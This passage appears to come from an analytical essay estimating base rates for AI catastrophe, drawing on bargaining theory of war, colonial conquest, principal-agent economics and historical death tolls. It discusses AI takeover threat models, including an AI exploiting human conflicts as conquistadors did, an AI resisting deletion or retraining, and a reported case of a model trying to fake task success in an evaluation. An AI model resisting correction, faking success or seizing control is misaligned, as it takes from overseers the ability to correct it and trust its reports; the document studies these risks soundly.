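Another reason is that no court can hold a state to its promises. Suppose one side would win a war today with probability 0.8, but its rival is growing and that probability will soon fall to 0.5. War does each side damage worth 0.1 of what is in dispute. If the declining side fights now, it gets 0.7 on average after the damage. If it waits, the rival will be able to get 0.4 by fighting and so will concede at most 0.6, whatever it promises now. The declining side therefore does better by fighting now. In general, this is true when the fall in its chance of winning (here 0.3) is larger than the two sides' combined damage (here 0.2).

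Fearon points out that a shift in power can't explain a war by itself, since the rising side has a strong incentive to make concessions to avoid an attack while it is weak. If the declining side could keep 0.75 permanently, both sides would be better off than in a war today, which would leave the rising side with only 0.1. But the rising side would want to renegotiate once it was stronger, and both sides know that in advance.

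Even giving up the whole stake at the start may not let the rival prevent a war. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Applications* work through a version with two rounds, each with its own stake of 1, in which a war in the first round decides both. With the same numbers, the declining side expects 1.5 from fighting at once (0.8 in each round, minus 0.1 for the war). If the rival gives away the whole first stake and then drives the hardest bargain it can in the second round, the declining side gets only 1.4 (1 plus 0.4), so it still does better by fighting. If its chance of winning had been due to fall only to 0.65, the same concession would have brought its total to 1.55, and the two sides could have stayed at peace.

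The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things that seem impossible to divide are really commitment problems too. If so, peace depends mostly on whether each side can trust the other to keep a deal after circumstances change.

### Would people and AI fight?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, reason strategically and have goals that conflict with human goals. Goldstein thinks such systems and humanity would be more likely to fight than two human states in the same position.

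Humans and AIs would find it harder than rival human groups do to agree on who would win a war. A score on a multiple-choice benchmark doesn't translate into odds of military victory, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. Many people might also put humanity's chance of winning at 100%, because they can't imagine AI as anything except an obedient tool. Someone who is certain of winning has no reason to bargain.

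The balance of power would also be shifting, perhaps suddenly. People would have a motive to strike before AI became too strong, and the AI would have reason to expect this. Goldstein adds that some of the most obvious compromises would shift power too. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI, and letting it improve itself would strengthen it. States have the same difficulty when they bargain over high ground such as the Golan Heights, which gives an advantage to whichever state holds it.

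A war might also be harder to limit once it began. Enemies often stop at a river, or refrain from using gas, because each expects the other to observe the same limit. Goldstein notes that this usually depends on both having something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein's suggested remedies include capping the growth of AI capabilities and even giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica.

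Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider what the law could do about conflict between humans and AI systems. An AI system is property today, so its owner may delete or retrain it at will, and a system whose goals differ from its owner's has reason to resist. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other side does, each does better by attacking, even though both would do better if neither attacked than if both did.

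Their solution is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to start a war would be worthless, since a breach might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than a successful attack.

A legal right against deletion would work less reliably, because whatever it gives to AI systems it takes from people. It can keep the peace with the numbers above, but not if a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000. In that case, the AI systems would need more than 1,000 to obey, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI systems alone, but the total available is too small to give both sides what they need.

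Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That holds only if the parties are very patient. In their example, if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3,000 in total, and attacking is better. Trading is better only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. The payoffs are only illustrative, but an AI that expected to be shut down within months, or to stop needing people within a few years, would have little reason to be patient.

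Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that, even with contract rights, a side that expects an attack does best to attack first, so the two sides still have to trust each other. They recognize that rights could let an AI buy the resources to become too strong to resist. They would make the rights conditional on not using wealth in this way, and they argue that without rights the conflict would come sooner.

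Evidence that trade promotes peace comes from studies of people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners.

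Both papers also deal only with AI of middling power. Salib and Goldstein say that people can still control today's systems by switching them off, so there is nothing to bargain over. Goldstein compares a vastly stronger AI to people stepping on ant-hills. If AI capabilities keep growing at roughly the recent pace, AI might move through the range where bargaining matters faster than a legislature can pass a law.

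*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that people can't. If so, they may solve some commitment problems among themselves more easily, which could prevent wars between them but might also help them form alliances against people.

A war over AI could also be fought entirely between humans. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that Fearon's two causes create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to building superintelligence. The historical record applies most directly to this case, because people would be on both sides.

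### How often rivals fight, and how it ends

The best-known count is in *Destined for War* (2017), by the political scientist Graham Allison. He found 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. That is 75%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval would run from 48% to 93% even if the cases were a random sample.

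Allison's cases weren't a random sample. Critics, including the political scientist Steve Chan, object to how he chose and classified them. Historians write more about rivalries that ended in war, so a list of famous rivalries will make war look more common than it was. Some of the cases also fit his theory poorly. When Japan attacked the United States in 1941, its economy was about a fifth the size of America's and nowhere near overtaking it.

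Allison's two cases since 1945, the Cold War and the rise of reunified Germany, both ended peacefully. One explanation, based on Fearon's model, is that nuclear weapons made war so destructive that almost any deal was better. But two cases are too few to show that such rivalries now lead to war less often.

Deaths in wars between states have a heavy-tailed distribution. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, analysed 95 such wars from 1823 to 2003 and found that, among the larger ones, a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare. The costs of nuclear accidents follow almost the same pattern. Clauset also found that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century before it counted as a statistically clear change. A commenter on *The puzzle of war*, an online explainer, estimates that annual conflict deaths as a share of world population fell by nearly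 half per century between 1400 and 2000. But time explains only about 8% of the variation, so the trend is a poor guide to any particular year.

The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's people in six years. No well-documented war has killed 10% in five years, the threshold for a global catastrophe in the forecasting surveys.

Extermination is much rarer than war. The winner did not wipe out the loser's population in any of Allison's 12 wars. But conquest was common. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal pointed out in *State Death* that about half of the countries on a map of the world from 1816 no longer exist, though few have disappeared since 1945. The people of those countries mostly lived on under other governments. A forecaster relying on this record should give takeover a far higher probability than extinction.

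Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, use this history to object to the argument from more capable species. Powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonies eventually became independent. This is a fair point, but it suffers from survivorship bias, because peoples that colonists destroyed have no country to become independent.

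Mass killers have also tended to choose victims who couldn't fight back. In the 1750s Qing armies and smallpox killed most of the Dzungars, a people of several hundred thousand on the Central Asian steppe, after their state had collapsed into civil war. The Jews whom Nazi Germany murdered had no state or army.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give a similar answer to a critic who said that states with conflicting goals seldom destroy each other. States restrain each other by threatening damage, which requires roughly comparable power, and people might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. The philosophers also consider a world with many powerful AI systems, some of which share human values. If these systems bargained, people might keep a share of the world's resources through the friendly ones, which is safer than relying on a single system. But if the systems fought,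 or if the unfriendly ones were stronger, people could end up with much less. If AI really would be vastly more powerful than people, contacts between very unequal societies are more relevant cases than wars between great powers.

### The conquest of the Americas

The largest of these contacts began in 1492. In 2019, Alexander Koch and three colleagues combined 119 regional estimates and concluded that about 60 million people lived in the Americas before Europeans arrived, and that the population fell by 90% within roughly a century. That was a loss of about 55 million people, or a tenth of the world's population. Other estimates of the original population range from about 8 million to over 100 million, so the loss could have been much smaller or larger.

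Even if 55 million people died, the deaths would not count as a global catastrophe under the surveys' definition, because they occurred over a century rather than within five years. They also did not amount to human extinction, although many individual peoples disappeared.

Disease caused most of the deaths. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac within months of his taking power. Forced labour, hunger and flight made the epidemics worse, so the causes can't be separated neatly. But a forecaster can learn more about pathogens than about planning from most of these deaths, and risks counting them twice by using both the organism class and the rival-agent class.

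The political conquest of Mexico and Peru is better evidence about opponents who plan. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. They had steel, guns and horses, but the Aztecs drove them out of the capital in 1520 and killed hundreds. Cortés took the city the next year with the help of tens of thousands of local allies, especially from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had just won a civil war. They also found allies among peoples the Incas had conquered.

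In 2020 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used Cortés and Pizarro as precedents for an AI takeover. Kokotajlo argued that they had only a moderate lead in technology and more experience of certain kinds of war and diplomacy, and that this was enough to take over much larger societies within a few years. An AI might therefore not need weapons far beyond ours, and could instead exploit existing human conflicts. Kokotajlo's third example, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, matters because he seized ports around the Indian Ocean without as much help from disease as Cortés and Pizarro had.

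Historians such as Matthew Restall have objected to the traditional story that a few exceptional Europeans conquered Mexico. From the Tlaxcalan point of view, Tlaxcala used the Spanish to defeat its enemy. This weakens the claim about 500 men, but it doesn't make the precedent less worrying. The Tlaxcalans gained real privileges and still ended up as subjects of the Spanish king. A government that used a powerful AI against its rivals could make the same mistake.

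A more serious problem is that Kokotajlo chose three successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida, and four survived. The Mapuche in southern Chile held off the Spanish for centuries. Nobody seems to have counted all such expeditions, so we know that a small force can take over a large society but not how often such attempts succeed.

The comparison also fails in other ways. The conquistadors kept receiving reinforcements by ship, while an escaped AI would have no homeland to send help, though it might be able to copy itself. The Aztecs knew nothing about Spain before 1519, whereas people have been building and testing AI systems for years.

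### Did the victors need the people they spared?

One explanation for why conquerors seldom exterminate the people they conquer is that those people are more valuable alive. According to the official history of the Yuan dynasty, around 1230 some Mongols wanted to clear northern China of its people and turn it into pasture. Yelü Chucai, an adviser to the Great Khan Ögedei, prevented this by calculating how much silver, silk and grain the population could pay in tax.

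Native people fared worse in California, where many newcomers wanted land and gold more than workers. Their population there fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870. Disease and hunger caused much of the loss, but militias and vigilantes also killed thousands.

But being needed did not always protect people. The Spanish on Hispaniola depended on the labour of the Taíno but worked them to death. A count in 1514 found about 26,000 Taíno, and by the late 1540s a Spanish chronicler doubted that 500 were left. The colonists replaced them with people they had enslaved elsewhere. In German South West Africa, the governor warned in 1904 that the colony needed the Herero as labourers and cattle breeders. A general ordered their destruction later that year. The government in Berlin withdrew the order after two months, but most of the Herero died.

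Strong groups also spare people they have no use for. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, pay India no taxes and do no work for it. India could easily remove them, but it forbids anyone to go near them. Their protection depends entirely on what Indian governments and voters think is right. If AI needed neither our labour nor our taxes, our safety would likewise depend on what it valued, and also on what we could still do to stop it.

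Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if people have nothing to offer, but they don't think this is inevitable. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and pays an accountant $300 to do her taxes. She could do them herself in half an hour, but she can earn $500 in that time. An AI that was better than people at everything might hire them for a similar reason. If it were short of computer chips, it could pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for more valuable work. If it were short of energy, people would be competing with it for that energy, and it would do better to take the power stations.

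Comparative advantage, the principle behind the lawyer's example, shows that some trade is worthwhile, but not that it pays enough to live on. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could pull as much as ever, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. People are in a stronger position because they own the land, factories and chips, and could live off this property as long as AI respected their claim to it. Salib and Goldstein warn that selling resources to AI would protect people only until the resources were handed over.

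### Employees, companies and armies

Most people with diverging interests aren't enemies. Employers and employees want different things, as do shareholders and managers, yet they work together every day. Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that does it the agent, and they have studied how much the principal loses when their interests differ.

Suppose a job succeeds with probability 0.8 if a worker makes an effort that costs the worker $10, and with probability 0.4 otherwise. The employer can see only whether the job succeeded, and pays a bonus $w$ if it did. The worker will make the effort if

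$$0.8w - 10 \ge 0.4w$$

so the bonus must be at least $25. The worker then earns $20 on average for $10 worth of effort. The extra $10 is an agency rent, the price that the employer pays for not being able to watch. It can't grow without limit, because an employer who finds the price too high can cancel the job.

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed this literature for what it implies about AI. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that it gives no reason to expect disaster from agents who are cleverer than their principals. Carlier and Davidson agreed that the losses in these models are usually bounded, but thought this told us little about AI. The models rarely include an agent far more capable than its principal, and they assume that someone will enforce the contract. In the example above, the rent does not depend on how clever the worker is. But the example assumes that the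 employer can recognise success, and a cleverer worker might be able to fake it, as GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do in METR's evaluation.

Grace and Young point out that a common argument for AI risk, that highly competent agents with the wrong goals will end up controlling the future, also seems to apply to companies. Anyone who makes the argument therefore has to explain why companies are not an existential risk. Grace and Young suggest that people protect themselves from companies, which are more competent than any individual, by keeping track of which ones they can trust and making them compete for customers.

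Employees can check a company's power by refusing an order, talking to a journalist or resigning, and governments have far more force than any company. A company staffed by AI would lack the employee check unless its AI systems were willing to refuse or report harmful orders.

The East India Company shows that a corporation can carry out a takeover when the checks on it are weak, though it did not cause an extinction. It was a London trading firm whose operations in India were months away by sea from the government that had chartered it. In 1765 it won the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it kept collecting them during the famine of 1770, which killed at least a million people and perhaps many more. By the early nineteenth century it had some 200,000 soldiers and controlled much of India. The British government did not take control from it until 1858, after a huge rebellion.

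An army is the clearest example of an agent that its principal can't take to court. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. The plotters usually wanted to replace the government, not kill the population they would then have to govern. A company that uses AI to write software today is like an employer, since it can end the arrangement whenever it likes. If governments gave AI systems control of weapons and power grids and could no longer take it back, the record of coups would be a better guide than that of employment contracts.

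## What numbers come out of each class?

A forecaster who wants a probability from these records has to decide what counts as a case and as a catastrophe, then count them. Few people have done this for AI. The fullest attempt is Freitas-Groff's 2023 study, *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which won a second prize in the AI Worldviews Contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Freitas-Groff calls it a rough, non-academic exercise and invites readers to change the weights in the spreadsheet.

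Estimates for extinction range from practically zero to 67%. Most of that spread comes from choices about how to count, and only a little from uncertainty about what happened.

### Six classes and two outcomes

Freitas-Groff asks how likely superhuman AI is to cause human extinction, and what share of the resources otherwise available to people it would end up controlling. He uses that share as a measure of takeover. The measure is loose because an AI that controlled a large share could in theory leave people better off.

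He averages the estimates within each of six classes, giving less weight to those that repeat each other or seem far-fetched. He then averages across the classes, giving the most weight to more capable species, the second most to known extinction threats, and far less to the rest. The table gives his weighted arithmetic means for the first fifty years of superhuman AI.

| Class | Chance of human extinction | Share of resources controlled |
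|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | no estimate |
| Past technologies | 3.9% | 14% |
| More capable species | 6.7% | 6% |
| Governments and companies | no estimate | 20% |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% | 31% |
| Defects in consumer products | 2.3% | no estimate |
| All classes, weighted | 3.8% | 16% |

The known threats include asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and biological attacks. None has caused human extinction, so these figures come from models. The highest is 0.056% over fifty years for bioterrorism, which depends on fitting a curve to past attacks and extending it to eight billion deaths. Freitas-Groff expects figures from this class to be too low for AI, because killing everyone by accident is hard and something that pursues goals might manage it more easily.

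He puts little trust in the last two classes. For products, the estimates range from about one in five billion, the chance of dying from recalled meat, to 58.5%, the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years. An average of the two estimates depends almost entirely on how bad a defect must be to resemble a catastrophe.

A forecaster who uses the figures for existing AI systems has to decide whether "the risk from AI" means the risk from one system or from all of them. Only about 0.03% of the AI companies founded since 1982 had a "critical" incident, meaning one that killed or nearly killed many people or caused serious disruption on a national scale. But if those companies' histories were repeated, the chance of at least one critical incident would be 99%. When Freitas-Groff assumed a separate, independent risk for every new system, his extinction estimate was ten to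 a hundred times higher than when he treated superhuman AI as a single event.

The resource shares also mix very different quantities. The 14% for past technologies is the chance that a major invention transforms the world as writing or the Industrial Revolution did, not a share of resources. For governments and companies, the measures range from the 9% of global assets that governments own to the 99.9% of people who are citizens of some state. Being a citizen of a state is very different from being one of its resources, and dropping that entry would noticeably lower the average.

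### Ten inventions and no extinctions

None of the many inventions that have looked dangerous has wiped out humanity, so the observed base rate is zero. But a short run of safe inventions can't prove that the next one is safe. Freitas-Groff therefore starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible value of the chance of catastrophe seems before any cases are considered, and updates it using the record.

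He uses the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, also called the Jeffreys prior, which has a mean of 50%. After $n$ threatening inventions and no extinctions, the updated distribution is Beta(0.5, $n$ + 0.5), and its mean is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + (n + 0.5)} = \frac{1}{2 + 2n}$$

This is the same as adding one imaginary invention to the record and counting it as half an extinction. The estimate is 1/22 (4.5%) with 10 real inventions and 1/184 (0.5%) with 91.

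He made both counts by going through a timeline of historic inventions and picking out those for which he could construct a story about an extinction-like disaster. They fell into about ten distinct categories, or about 91 inventions counted individually. A third method started from the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly call extinction risks, and gave about seven past inventions and a chance of 5.9%. These figures cover the first ten years after an invention. The fifty-year figures are slightly higher, at 5.0%, 0.6% and 6.3%, presumably because fewer inventions are that old. Their weighted mean is the 3.9% in the table.

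The 4.5% and the 0.5% come from the same history of technology, but with the technologies counted differently. Splitting "explosives" into gunpowder, nitroglycerine and dynamite, for example, lowers the estimated risk from AI.

The prior matters even more. A forecaster who starts from a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which treats every chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gets an estimate of $1/(n+2)$. A forecaster who thinks a threatening invention has about a 1% chance of causing extinction, and gives that belief as little weight as Freitas-Groff gives his, could use Beta(0.01, 0.99) and get $0.01/(n+1)$.

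| Starting belief | After 10 safe inventions | After 91 safe inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), mean 50% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), mean 50% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99), mean 1% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Freitas-Groff thinks his figure should perhaps serve as an upper bound, because it starts from even odds and leaves out everything else people know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

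He also reports a much higher number for this class, and it is easy to misread. For each count he works out how high the chance of extinction per invention could be before a record this clean became very surprising, with a probability below 1%. That chance is

$$q = 1 - 0.01^{1/n}$$

For the nine categories of invention that are at least fifty years old, $q$ is 40%, because someone who faced a 40% risk nine times would still have a 1% chance of surviving all nine. For 81 separate inventions, $q$ is 5.5%. The 40% figure is high because nine trials rule out very little, so it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. To rule out a 1% risk by the same standard, humanity would need to survive about 460 threatening inventions.

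Two more problems would remain even if everyone agreed on the count. Some of the trials aren't over. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 without causing human extinction, but they still could. The number of recorded human extinctions was also bound to be zero, because nobody would have survived to record one.

### Half the large mammals, divided by eight

The numbers for the species class come from past extinctions of large mammals. *Historical and current distribution ranges and loss of mega-herbivores and carnivores* reports that half the species and two thirds of the genera of mammals heavier than 44 kilograms died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. If AI is to humans what humans were to those animals, the base rate of extinction is 50% counting by species or 67% counting by genus.

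Because humans aren't the only clever animals, Freitas-Groff also counts the other apes as "relatively superintelligent" species. As far as he knows, none of them has caused widespread extinctions. He therefore averages the 50% figure for humans over all eight living species of great ape, including humans, which gives 6.25%. Averaging over all primates, about 450 species, gives 0.11%.

| Losses counted | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
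|---|---|---|---|
| Species of large mammal | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Genera of large mammal | 67% | 17% | 0.9% |
| All mammal species, projected over the next 100 years | 16% | 2% | 0.04% |

(The denominators in the row for genera are 4 great ape genera and 72 primate genera.) The figures he adds for invasive mammals are all low. Each predatory mammal that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and introduced plant-eaters didn't raise it.

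The division is defensible if the class is "animals with large brains that use tools", but it makes less sense if the class is "newcomers that can outwit everything already living there", because gorillas have never fit that description. Superhuman AI would by definition be more capable than people, so it seems closer to the human case than to the average of humans and seven other apes. Freitas-Groff partly agrees, noting that humans may be a special case because they are the most intelligent species, in which case the threat from superintelligent AI could be larger than the human threat to other animals.

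The dispute over climate's part in these losses affects the estimate much less than the choice of class does. Choosing primates over great apes lowers the estimate by a factor of 56. If climate caused a quarter of the losses, the human share would fall only from 50% to 37.5%, and the great-ape figure from 6.25% to 4.7%. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a review of the evidence, finds little support for any major influence of climate.

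Body size makes more difference than climate. *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft by the Berkeley AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, gives the losses by weight. About 10% of mammal species between 10 and 50 kilograms died out in that period, compared with 36% of those between 50 and 150 kilograms, which would include adult humans, and 79% of those above 1,000 kilograms. Weight is a stand-in for slow breeding and small populations, though, and there are eight billion people, so the 36% figure may overstate the risk to humans.

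The 6.7% in the first table also depends on a guess about how fast AI will act. Freitas-Groff measures time in two ways. The first uses calendar years and assumes AI works as slowly as early humans, who took thousands of years to cause extinctions, so the human-based estimates for fifty years are zero. The second measures time by the amount of computation, using a published forecast of the computing power available to AI. By that measure, AI gets through the equivalent of all human prehistory within fifty years, so the fifty-year estimates include the full losses. The ten-year estimates include about a quarter of them.

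He then mixes the clocks. His 6% for the share of resources is exactly half of the 12% he expects a newly capable species to control eventually, because he gives each clock half the weight. The 20% for governments and companies is half of 40% for the same reason. (For extinction, a more detailed table in the study has 8.2% where the summary has 6.7%.)

### Why the average is both 4% and 0.03%

Freitas-Groff gives his overall result for extinction as a mean of "~0.03%-4%". The two figures are different averages of the same estimates, not the ends of a margin of error.

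The 4% is the ordinary weighted average, 3.75% before rounding. The 0.03% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it with equal weights, one turns each of $k$ probabilities into odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the $k$-th root:

$$\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/k}$$

An arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest estimates. If one estimate is 10% and another is 0.001%, their arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the second estimate were one in a trillion. The geometric mean of the same pair is about 0.1%, and it falls whenever either estimate falls.

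The two classes with the most weight, more capable species and known threats, account for nearly all of the gap between the overall arithmetic mean of 3.75% and the overall geometric mean of 0.03%. The arithmetic mean is 6.7% for species and 0.005% for known threats. The average of those two numbers is 3.3%, close to the overall 3.75%. The geometric means are much lower, at 0.52% for species and 0.0004% for known threats, because both classes contain some tiny estimates. The geometric mean of those two numbers is 0.014%, near the overall 0.03%. The megafauna estimates are therefore largely responsible for the high arithmetic mean, while the estimates for asteroids and exploding stars pull the geometric mean down.

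Geometric means are also sensitive to entries that hardly anyone would think about. One threat on the list is a collapse of the vacuum of space, with a yearly chance of about $10^{-660}$. This entry has no noticeable effect on an arithmetic mean, but it would pull an unadjusted geometric mean for the whole class down to practically zero. Freitas-Groff avoids this by replacing zeros and ones with the next most extreme value in the list. Which kind of average makes sense depends on what the forecaster thinks the disagreement between the classes represents.

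For AI control of resources, he reports a mean of 16% to 26%. The 16% is the arithmetic mean, but the 26% looks like an error, because the fifty-year geometric mean should fall between his geometric means for ten years (0.8%) and the whole future (3.3%). That figure doesn't affect his qualitative conclusion. By either kind of average, AI control over much of what people now control is several times more likely than extinction, which he says surprised him.

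Across all the classes, he concludes that history is consistent with a wide range of probabilities. He finds extinction risks in the single or low double digits reasonable. A forecaster can get above about 50% only by using the large mammals alone, without dividing the result by anything. For comparison, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

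### The missing figure for human conflict

The table has no extinction estimate from conflict between human groups. The row for governments and companies measures only how much they own or control. Freitas-Groff considered using the disappearance of indigenous peoples, and cites a projection that 90% of minority languages will die out. He left it out because much of this kind of disappearance is absorption, in which a language dies out but its speakers' descendants survive and speak another language, such as Spanish.

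Data from New Guinea show how much this matters. In 1995 the anthropologists Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson collected extinction rates for small groups there. Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, reports their results. In one generation of 25 years, between 1.6% and 31.3% of the clans in a people went extinct, with a median of 16.7%. Over fifty years the median compounds to

$$1 - (1 - 0.167)^2 \approx 31\%$$

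That would be by far the highest extinction figure in the first table, but it mostly measures clans breaking up, not all their members dying. Typically a clan lost a war to its neighbours and most of its members scattered to live with relatives in other clans. Even so, among the Mae Enga, one of the peoples in the data, an estimated 35% of men died of causes related to war.

The rate also depends on the size of the group. Turchin points out that New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, so whole language groups must have died out very rarely, even though clans within them disappeared all the time. A forecaster could therefore use the same island to support a figure of 31% by counting clans, or one close to zero by counting language groups. Members of defeated clans also survived because they could join other groups, which humanity as a whole could not do.

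One could also apply the zero-events formula to wars. None of the 12 wars on Graham Allison's list of power struggles ended with the winner wiping out the loser's population, which gives 1/26, or 3.8%. None of the 95 wars between states that Aaron Clauset analysed ended that way either, which gives 1/192, or 0.5%. These numbers are almost the same as those for technology, and they likewise reflect the length of the list and the prior.

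A proper figure would require a list of encounters between groups that includes the ones nobody wrote about because they ended quietly. It would also require a fixed group size, a way to separate killing, absorption and disease, and, most of all, some measure of how unequal the two sides were. Historians have enough material to attempt this for, say, first contacts between Europeans and other peoples since 1492, but no one seems to have done it.

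Neanderthals, another human species, may be a better match because they lived on much the same food as our ancestors. They died out about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of our ancestors' arrival in Europe. It isn't clear whether to count this as an extinction caused by a rival, because the two groups interbred and researchers still dispute how far our ancestors were responsible.

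### One outcome for every class

Some of the disagreement between the classes comes from measuring different things, such as extinct species in one and recalled cars or government budgets in another. A fairer comparison would look at what has caused a single outcome, such as the death of a given share of humanity within a few years.

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the published version of his draft, Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. Eighty-five events killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labour and three natural disasters.

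His stricter list contains the 17 events that killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade. Eight were famines, five were epidemics and four were wars. (These counts come from his table; his text gives four epidemics and five wars.) The technological disasters he looked at killed far too few people to make either list.

That zero depends partly on how deaths are classified. Tanks, bombers and poison gas did much of the killing in the two world wars, and those deaths count under "war". The tool class as usually defined includes misuse as well as accidents, so a forecaster could reasonably move some of the wars into it. But no accident with a machine has ever killed even one in a thousand people worldwide.

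#### How often does an event kill a tenth of humanity?

Eleven of the 17 events began after 1500, a rate of about one every fifty years, or 2% a year. None of the eleven killed close to 10% of humanity, the threshold for a global catastrophe in the forecasting surveys. The worst, the Second World War, killed 3.1%.

Steinhardt's rate for a 10% event therefore comes from a curve. Above the 1% mark, the number of events falls roughly in proportion to their severity, so an event that kills ten times as large a share is ten times as rare. That turns 2% a year into 0.2% a year, or one event every 500 years. If the rate stays constant from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100, the chance of at least one is

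$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{74} \approx 14\%$$

This is the chance of a global catastrophe from every historical cause together, before anyone adds AI.

Two epidemics on the full list killed more than 10% of humanity. The Black Death killed 27% between 1346 and 1353, and the Plague of Justinian killed 15% between 541 and 549. Both lasted longer than the surveys' five-year limit. At its average pace, the Black Death would still have killed more than 10% within five years, but the Plague of Justinian would have killed about 9%. The list begins in 230 BC, so two events in about 2,250 years make a rate of about 0.09% a year, which is less than half the curve's rate and implies a 6% chance of such an event by 2100.

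No such event has happened since 1500. Based on those years alone, the rate could be anything up to about 0.6% a year. (When something hasn't happened in $N$ years, $3/N$ is a standard upper limit at 95% confidence.) The chance of one by 2100 could then be as high as 35%. The 14% is a sensible middle value, but the record doesn't determine it.

#### What the list leaves out

Steinhardt thinks the list suffers from reporting bias. The number of recorded catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Even famines show this pattern, though they should have become rarer as farming improved. Older disasters probably went unrecorded, especially outside Europe and China, and correcting for this would raise the rate.

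Correcting other errors would lower the rate. Eight of the eleven events since 1500 killed between 1.1% and 1.4% of humanity, barely above the threshold. If the true tolls were a third lower, only three events would remain. Overcounts that large are plausible. The list gives 10 million deaths for the Bengal famine of 1770, but some historians think the true number was a small fraction of that.

The rate may also have changed. Nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century were severe enough for the wider list, compared with one in the second half. The number of wars fell from five to one. Steinhardt hopes the improvement in food supply will last but is less confident that the peace will. Using only the years since 1960 would give a much lower figure, based on a shorter record.

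The ten-year limit excludes slow disasters. The conquest of the Americas, which may have killed a tenth of humanity over a century, appears on the strict list only as two epidemics in Mexico. If AI harmed people gradually over several decades, the harm wouldn't appear on a list like this one.

Extending the curve to extinction doesn't work. If an event that kills 10% of humanity happens once in 500 years, the same rule predicts one that kills everyone once in 5,000 years. Our species is about 300,000 years old, so the rule implies that we should already have gone extinct about sixty times. It must break down somewhere above 10%, but we can't tell from the list where. It also breaks down at the lower end, since events that killed 0.1% of humanity were less than half as common as it predicts.

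#### Splitting the rate by class

The same list gives a figure for the same outcome in each class. Each figure below is the number of strict catastrophes in that class since 1500, divided by the 523 years the list covers, divided again by ten to reach the 10% threshold, and compounded to 2100. For technological accidents, the count is half an event, following the Jeffreys prior.

| Cause | Events since 1500 that killed at least 1% | Chance by 2100 of one that kills 10% |
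|---|---|---|
| Technological accident | 0 | 0.7% |
| Epidemic | 3 | 4% |
| War | 2 | 3% |
| Famine | 6 | 8% |

The counts are tiny, so each figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. But the tool, organism and rival-agent classes now differ by a factor of about six, whereas Freitas-Groff's highest and lowest classes differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Much of the apparent conflict between the classes comes from measuring different outcomes. (Famine doesn't belong to any of the three classes, although governments caused or worsened many of the famines on the list.)

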